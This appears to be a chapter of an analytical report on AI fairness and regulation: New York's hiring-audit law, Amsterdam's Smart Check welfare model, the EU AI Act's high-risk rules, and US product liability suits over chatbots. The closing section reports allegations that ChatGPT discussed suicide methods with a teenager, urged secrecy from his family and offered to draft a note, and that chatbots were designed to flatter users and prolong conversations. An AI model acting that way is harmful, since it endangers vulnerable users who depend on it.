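If a group has 100 known applicants, 45 of whom were selected, and the demographics of another 25 applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. If the most-selected group's rate is 50%, the reported ratio of 0.90 could be as low as 0.72. In the audits that disclosed how many people had unknown demographics, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since those people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

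### Who complied

Evidence on compliance has been discouraging from the start. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

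Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. People in the audit industry told the same research group that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Those clients' lawyers probably weighed the maximum city fine of $1,500 per violation per day against the risk that a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit. A law that relies on publicity but sets no pass mark gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to publish them.

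Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 showed worse results for the tools. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The difference from the earlier study is partly due to how audits were counted, since an audit can report more than 20 ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Audits remained rare, and the researchers found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, so the gap overstates evasion by an unknown amount.

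The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main numbers. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to make one, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The department received very few complaints in those two years, but because so many calls failed to reach it, this is not evidence that employers were obeying the law.

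DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 follows New York in requiring employers to tell candidates about automated tools, but it does not require bias audits. Courts may still consider an employer's own tests for bias. Unlike New York, Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

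Employers now have less reason to fear that the EEOC will act on a published ratio that shows a disparity, though private lawsuits remain possible. President Trump rejected disparate impact as a legal theory in 2025, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing it contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

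### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

An algorithm was central to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. It gave the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports access to its welfare model, Smart Check, and ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Lighthouse published the results in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

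People in Amsterdam who receive more welfare than they are entitled to must pay it back, and some end up in debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city wanted to use a model to prevent this, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Investigations also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Officials can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and choose them more accurately. It projected that up to 125 people would avoid debt collection and that the city would save €2.4 million a year, according to the *MIT Technology Review* story, which the Pulitzer Center republished.

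Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and flagged those above a set score for investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, but knew other data could act as proxies for them. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the caseworkers' prejudices.

### Four measures of the same model

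Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested for bias. Investigators re-examined applications that the first model had flagged to see which flags were justified, with no consequences for the applicants. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways, using the same results.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
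|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those whose applications were sound | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but it was unfair to Dutch applicants by the fourth because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

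Amsterdam chose the false positive share, on the grounds that wrongful investigations do harm and that each group should bear an equal part of the burden. This measure is reasonable for comparing the burden on groups, but it can understate the danger to an individual. Non-Dutch applicants as a whole were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, but among applicants who had made no mistake, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The figures differ because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had made no mistake, and only those applicants could be wrongly flagged.

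A better model could not have equalised all four measures. Let *p* be a group's base rate, here the proportion of its applications that really merit investigation. Let *c* be the proportion of those that the model catches, and *d* the false discovery rate. For every correct flag there are *d*/(1 − *d*) wrong ones, so the false positive rate is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *c* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If two groups have the same *c* and *d* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model catches nobody or never flags anyone wrongly.

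In a hypothetical example, a model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 200 applications merit investigation, and in group B, 100 do. The model catches half of these in each group, and half of its flags in each group are wrong. It therefore flags 200 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, and 100 people in group B, 50 of them wrongly. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but among people whose applications don't merit investigation, the model flags 12.5% in group A (100 of 800) and 5.6% in group B (50 of 900).

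Suppose the city insists on equal false positive shares and cuts the wrong flags in group A to 50. If half of group A's flags are still wrong, the model makes only 50 correct ones there, so it catches a quarter of the bad applications in group A, compared with half in group B. The false positive rates still differ slightly, at 6.3% in group A and 5.6% in group B.

When base rates differ between groups, a model cannot treat them equally on every measure, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse therefore overstates the problem when it compares reducing bias to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing it by one definition always increases it by another. A perfect model would never flag anyone wrongly, and groups would differ only in how often they were flagged. The true base rates would still be hard to know, because estimates of them depend on investigators' judgements,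 which may be biased.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task, and found the opposite bias. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

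The team reweighted the training data to correct the model's bias against migrants. Among past applications that merited investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the opposite for sound applications. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between a migrant background and an application that merited investigation.

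This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap between everyone else and full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city said the model treated groups more equally than staff did "on almost all sensitive characteristics".

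In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

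The training data was part of the problem because it didn't match the real workload. More than half of the past cases in it merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks a higher cut-off score could have prevented the excess flags but has no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Small numbers may explain some of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, that probability would drop to about 4%. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but can't reliably detect a moderate one, especially when the testers compare many groups.

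De Koning, the project manager, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he didn't think that was reason enough to scrap it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

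### The objection that no measure answered

The most fundamental criticism came before any of these results, from Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led the team to drop several variables, including age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes these comments as "valuable input". But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that using an algorithm on all applications was "disproportionate" because only about 3% were fraudulent.

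This is the proportionality argument from the earlier bank records example, and spreading the wrongful investigations evenly does not answer it. The city's reply was that caseworkers already screened every application, and a more accurate model would have meant fewer intrusive investigations. But in the pilot, the model was not more accurate. De Koning attributed the council's opposition to "too much emotion" and fear of another scandal, which does not address what the council wrote.

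The city also completed a human rights impact assessment, but still went ahead with the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had opposed it, said the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" on what was "fundamentally a bad idea". He also warned that fixing the bias against migrants overall could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. New York's audits include combinations of race and sex, but each further subdivision leaves fewer people in each group, and the ratios eventually become as unreliable as the one for 20 Native American applicants.

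When they use real data, both tests measure what happened to real people, unlike benchmarks such as BBQ, a set of written questions that tests language models for stereotypes. With enough cases, they can show that a system's results differ between groups, but they can't identify which people it rejected unfairly or count those who never applied because they expected to be turned away.

Discrimination tests make a machine's bias easier to see than a person's. When Amsterdam dropped the Smart Check algorithm, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

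## Fundamental rights under product safety law in the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act classes both hiring tools like those in New York and welfare models like Smart Check as high-risk AI systems, a category that covers listed sensitive uses and AI built into regulated products. The provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test for them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU does not prescribe an impact ratio or any other fairness measure for these systems. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

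The procedure comes from EU laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, private standards bodies write the technical details, and the manufacturer declares that its product complies and attaches the CE mark. The EU has no general power to legislate on human rights. It passed the AI Act mainly under its power to set common rules for products sold in its single market. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit call the result a "legal medley" of product safety and fundamental rights law.

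A hypothetical program that ranks job applicants by their CVs shows how the procedure works. Its provider sells it to a supermarket chain and a city council. Both are deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system.

### Classification

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, for example if it is a safety component in a lift or a medical device that already needs an outside inspection. The 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), narrowed this category. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features that only add convenience or improve performance don't count.

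A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and welfare. The ranking tool is covered because it is used in hiring. Providers of listed systems can opt out if they document that their system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a common format. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants by their likely suitability is profiling.

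Unlike New York's law, the Act covers the ranking tool however much weight an employer gives its scores. The ranking tool's provider needs to write little at this stage, but the maker of the CV converter must keep a written assessment of why its product is exempt.

### Risk management and the accepted remainder

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the product's life. The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures to reduce them, starting with the design. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. It must then judge the remaining, or "residual", risk acceptable for each hazard and overall.

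One hazard of the ranking tool is that it might overlook well-qualified women. Suppose the tool leaves 12% of well-qualified men and 15% of well-qualified women off the shortlist in the provider's tests. The tool passes if the provider decided in advance to tolerate a gap of up to five percentage points, but it fails if the provider decided that no group may be overlooked over 20% more often than another, because 15% is 25% more than 12%.

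The Act leaves the choice of threshold to the provider, at least until there are technical standards. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's official documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

This step produces a risk management file containing the hazards, thresholds, test results and a judgement that the three-point gap is acceptable. That judgement does not bind a court. Under EU anti-discrimination law, an employer whose neutral-looking practice puts women at a particular disadvantage must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A provider could therefore judge a risk acceptable even though employers using its system cannot lawfully take that risk.

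### Data and accuracy

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the system to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people customers will use it on. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The provider of the ranking tool has to record where its CVs came from, which groups are missing or rare, and what it did about those gaps.

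Testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, subject to strict safeguards. The 2026 amendments extended this exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, and let providers of high-risk systems rely on it while they prepare for the new rules. Even where the law allows companies to collect the data, applicants may still decline to state their ethnicity, as many did in New York.

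Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which New York does not require. A later biopsy can show whether a medical scanner was right, but there is no such check for a tool that ranks job applicants. If the provider compares the rankings with past recruiters' choices, 90% accuracy means that the tool agrees with those recruiters 90% of the time, and it may reproduce their prejudices. If the provider uses later job performance instead, it has no data on applicants the recruiters rejected. A customer therefore has to read how the provider defined accuracy to interpret the figure.

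### Self-assessment and the CE mark

Before selling the tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For nearly all the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself, and no outsider has to repeat the test that found the three-point gap. The provider reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

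Providers of some biometric systems need an outside inspector, called a notified body, unless they fully apply the relevant standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the inspection that the product already needs. Independent checks before sale therefore focus on physical safety, and uses that mainly threaten rights usually get none.

A provider can simplify its assessment by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from European standards bodies and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider meets such a standard, authorities presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance in some other way.

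### After the sale

The provider must keep monitoring the tool once customers are using it, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Under the high-risk rules, a serious incident is a death, serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Commission has drafted guidance on how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident and when a provider counts as aware of it, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

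The harder problem with the ranking tool will be noticing the harm. People notice when a machine injures someone, but a woman whom the tool unfairly leaves off a shortlist looks like any other unsuccessful applicant. Somebody can see the bias only by comparing hundreds of outcomes, and most of those are in the employers' records.

National market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documents, test the system, order corrections and take the system off the market. They can act even when a system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or rights. This is an important safeguard when the provider did the original test itself. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The applicant would have to seek compensation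 under other laws.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider tests the tool before knowing who will apply for jobs at the supermarket chain or the council. Article 27 partly addresses this by requiring some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

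The city council must therefore assess the ranking tool before using it, but the supermarket chain does not have to, even if it receives a hundred times as many applications. A bank must assess its credit scoring but not its hiring. This is a large gap in a system meant to protect individuals, since most people work for private employers.

The assessment has to describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers can reuse data protection assessments that already contain the required information.

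| | Conformity assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out? | The provider, sometimes with a notified body | Certain deployers |
| What does it examine? | The product and its intended purpose | One organisation's use of the product |
| What is the main evidence? | Test results and technical documentation | An account of who could suffer harm, how, and what protects them |
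| What is the pass mark? | The Act's requirements, or a harmonised standard | None |
| What does it produce? | A declaration of conformity and a CE mark | A notification to the market surveillance authority |

Suppose the council wants to hire 20 social workers and expects 600 applications. The provider's file gives it error rates for men and women in general. The council's own assessment should consider whether the tool will rank people with long career gaps lower, many of whom have been ill or have cared for relatives. It should also record whether recruiters will read any CVs below the top 50, and who will answer a complaint. Much of this evidence is descriptive, and an engineer could not reproduce it in a laboratory. It can reveal a harm that the provider never thought to measure, but not how often that harm happens. For that, the council would need the provider's tests or its own, and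 Article 27 does not require it to run any.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the draft template that the Commission published on November 16, 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps implement the Act, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template is a questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27, with an explanatory notice on who must complete it and when. The public can comment until January 15, 2027, and a selected group of deployers will try it on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and notify the authority of the results, and an online version will be available.

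A common form will make assessments easier to compare, but it can't guarantee thoughtful answers. The US Justice Department, for example, entered "None" under key risks. Deployers in the EU don't need the authority's approval before they start using a system, and Article 27 does not explicitly require them to consider whether they need it at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised that question in its main objection.

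The Commission has also published a more demanding method, in advice for EU-funded researchers that is not official guidance. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) treats impact assessment as a process of planning, risk analysis and risk management, with a role for participation. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights.

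Mantelero's method keeps the ratings for different rights separate and bans averaging them, so good results on privacy can't offset a bad result on discrimination. If a system rates 1 out of 4 for its effect on three rights and 4 out of 4 for discrimination, the average is 1.75, which looks mild despite the maximum rating for discrimination.

### Does the medley under-deliver?

Almada and Petit argue that the Act tries to combine the best of product safety law and fundamental rights law but risks providing too little product safety and too little protection of rights. Nobody can check this against outcomes until the high-risk rules apply. But the Act's design already supports their concern about rights, because providers set their own thresholds, most listed uses need no outside check, and private employers are exempt from the impact assessment.

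The case is weaker on safety. Lifts and medical devices already have their own safety laws, inspectors and test methods, and would keep them even if the AI Act failed completely. The Act risks duplicating these laws, which the 2026 amendments try to reduce. The Commission can now limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law offers equivalent protection. The amendments also remove machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, stresses that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by August 2, 2028.

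Another objection is that technical committees write the standards. They are well placed to decide how large a test sample should be or how to report statistical uncertainty, but they have no mandate to decide how much more often an employer may overlook women than men. Amsterdam's elected officials answered to voters when they chose among four measures of fairness for Smart Check. If a committee wrote one of those measures into a harmonised standard, the measure would carry legal weight across the EU without elected officials having chosen it. Orwat and colleagues warned about hidden political choices of this kind.

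Outside groups can contribute to the committees' work. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The consumer group ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission can also refuse to list a weak standard. But commenting on a draft gives a group much less influence than deciding what goes into it, and companies can more easily afford to send staff to years of meetings than equality groups can. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed the Commission to make the process more open in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards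 for AI* (2026).

### Can one calculation cover both kinds of risk?

Gasiola and colleagues are more optimistic about combining the two traditions. They reject simply multiplying probability by severity, because a catastrophic but very unlikely harm can score low and escape regulation.

They propose a two-step balancing exercise that first weighs the harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weighs the remaining risk against the cost of regulating it. They combine this with a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators assess how severe a harm is and estimate its probability only if the severity is above a threshold.

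The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban does not rest on any estimate of how often the technology would cause harm. The Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical and safety reasons, so a system's category also depends on its purpose. Legislators chose the uses in Annex III for their severe effects, and probability becomes relevant later, when a provider claims that its own system poses no significant risk.

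The proposal works less well for the provider of the ranking tool, who has to decide under Article 9 whether a particular remaining risk is acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues accept that many rights have no monetary value and suggest ranking harms by severity instead. One difficulty is that a severity ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another, which balancing requires.

Suppose the tool has two possible settings, one with a 1% chance of a very severe harm to an applicant and the other with a 3% chance of a medium one. If the four levels of severity count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first setting scores 0.04 and the second 0.06, so the second is worse. If each level counts double the one below (1, 2, 4 and 8), the scores are 0.08 and 0.06, so the first is worse. Both scales put the levels in the same order, and the law does not specify how far apart the levels are.

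Looking at severity first avoids this multiplication, but if the threshold is "high", nobody has to estimate the probability of the medium harm, even if it affects most applicants. Gasiola and colleagues themselves point out that small harms can add up, as when social media posts each affect a user's mental health slightly. A regulator could treat a harm as more severe when it affects more people, but that requires estimating its frequency, which the method was supposed to postpone.

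The balancing exercise also doesn't separately assess necessity, the third step of the proportionality test. A court would consider whether the council could find good social workers by less intrusive means. The framework weighs the tool's benefits and compares ways of regulating the tool, but it doesn't require a comparison with not using it at all.

Gasiola and colleagues cite an EU court case as evidence that courts can put numbers on rights. The court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had transferred unlawfully. The payment compensated him for a past violation. It doesn't follow that an organisation may violate the right whenever the benefit exceeds €400.

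Their warning about "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation makes their risk look small, is more persuasive. A provider can do this with accurate figures by choosing what to count. If the ranking tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of a protected characteristic, the risk per application is 0.1%. For an employer with 5,000 independent applications a year, the chance of at least one such rejection is 99.3%.

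A provider can also gain from collecting less data. For example, it could check 60 files, find no discrimination and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues mention using the upper end of the plausible range instead. A provider would then gain from testing more. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 5% after 60 files with no discrimination found, and 0.1% after 3,000.

The same method can therefore be used to sort systems into categories under both ideas of risk, and good statistics can reveal when a provider understates its risks. But none of the paper's formulas determines how much discrimination is acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of method is political, and the Act currently leaves much of that choice to the companies it regulates.

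### Where the standards stand

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. It also reports that only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

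That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the standards bodies adopted it in July 2026 and that it took legal effect on October 14. It gives companies a concrete framework for responsibilities, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, mainly under Article 17 of the Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". But the standard concerns how a company works, and it doesn't set an acceptable gap between women's and men's results, so a provider could follow it faithfully and still sell a ranking tool that overlooks women. Standards in other areas, including risk management and cybersecurity, are still to come.

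### The 2026 delay

The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
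| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans added in 2026, including one on "nudifier" apps |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, and the Article 27 assessments |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to those models. The EU can enforce its rules for developers of the largest models 16 months before its rules for companies that rank job applicants or score borrowers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that enforcement has already begun, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*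 (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

According to the recitals published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the official reason for the delay is that standards were late and national authorities and inspection arrangements were slow to be set up, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, each provider would have had to invent its own thresholds, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged them differently. A large company can pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty more easily than a small one can. In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland also argued that companies and public bodies needed notice well before August 2026, and it opposed additions that might hold up the amendments.

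The delay hurts the people the rules were meant to protect. According to a working paper of the Council of the EU, no AI system counts as high-risk while the classification rules are suspended. As a result, even rights outside the postponed sections, such as the Article 86 right to an explanation, have no practical effect. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems. Privacy and anti-discrimination law still protect job applicants, but applicants must usually find out for themselves that something went wrong.

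The EU enforced its rules for general-purpose models without waiting for standards. European Parliament Research reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead. The comparison with the high-risk rules is imperfect, since one EU office can deal with a small number of model developers, while the high-risk rules cover many more companies and depend on national authorities. Still, the Commission could perhaps have offered providers of hiring and credit-scoring tools a similar interim code.

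The argument for delay based on missing standards is strongest for the accuracy and risk management requirements, because providers need to know how authorities will judge their tests. It hardly applies to Article 27, which needs a questionnaire, or to Article 86, which requires an employer to explain a decision to the person it rejected. The EU could have applied the classification rules and these two articles on time, or soon after, and postponed only the technical requirements. Deployers would have had less information from providers, but the city council would already have to write down whom its ranking tool might harm.

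## Chatbots and users in crisis as a product safety problem

The EU wrote its requirements for high-risk AI in advance and then postponed them. In the United States, tests of how chatbots treat suicidal or delusional users came after people had died. Families sued over the deaths, mainly under product liability law, and within months OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was publishing estimates of how often users showed signs of crisis and how well its models responded.

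### What a family has to prove

The family first has to show that the chatbot is a product, because product liability generally doesn't cover services. It then has to show a defect. A design defect makes every copy of a product unreasonably dangerous, even when the product works as the manufacturer intended. In a chatbot, the defect might be a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The family could separately claim a failure to warn, for example if the company never told parents that a child could become dependent on the chatbot.

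Courts judge a design by how people can be expected to use it, including foreseeable misuse. Carmakers have to design for crashes even though they don't intend them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users has to expect that some will be suicidal, whatever its terms of use forbid.

Families usually claim both strict liability and negligence. Even a careful company can lose on strict liability because that claim concerns the product, while negligence concerns the company's conduct, such as whether it rushed its testing. In many states, the plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. In California, a plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

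Causation is probably the hardest thing for a family to prove, because suicide usually has several causes and the family has to show that the chatbot was a substantial one. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on this question, decided case by case. It also argues that courts are unlikely to extend strict liability to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service.

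### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, shortly after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app had presented itself to her son as a real person and a lover, and that his mental health declined severely soon after he started using it. The defendants denied her claims and argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output.

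In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Her main ruling, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, was that the app is a product to the extent that the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights. Futurism reported that she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

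A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, while a character's gloomy opinion is expression. Excessive agreement is both, because a language model's design shows mainly in what it writes. One way to separate the design feature from the expression is to measure the model's tendency to agree over many conversations, which makes evaluations useful to both sides in court.

Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided either question.

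### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

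The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. They point to its stored memory of personal details, imitation of human empathy, sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users), constant availability, and responses designed to prolong conversations. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping it, and that the company cut safety testing short to release the model in May 2024.

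OpenAI called the teenager's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT was to blame. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. It also argued that he had misused the product, as Malik reported in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A test that counts referrals to crisis lines would score those 100 replies as successes, even if what the parents allege about other replies is true. Under product liability law, a jury would consider all of his use of the chatbot, including whether the safeguards worked as he continued to use it.

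National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". A California judge accepted a similar argument about Facebook in 2023, but a federal judge handling other social media cases chose to examine each feature separately. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove the company was careless.

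### The states' lawsuits

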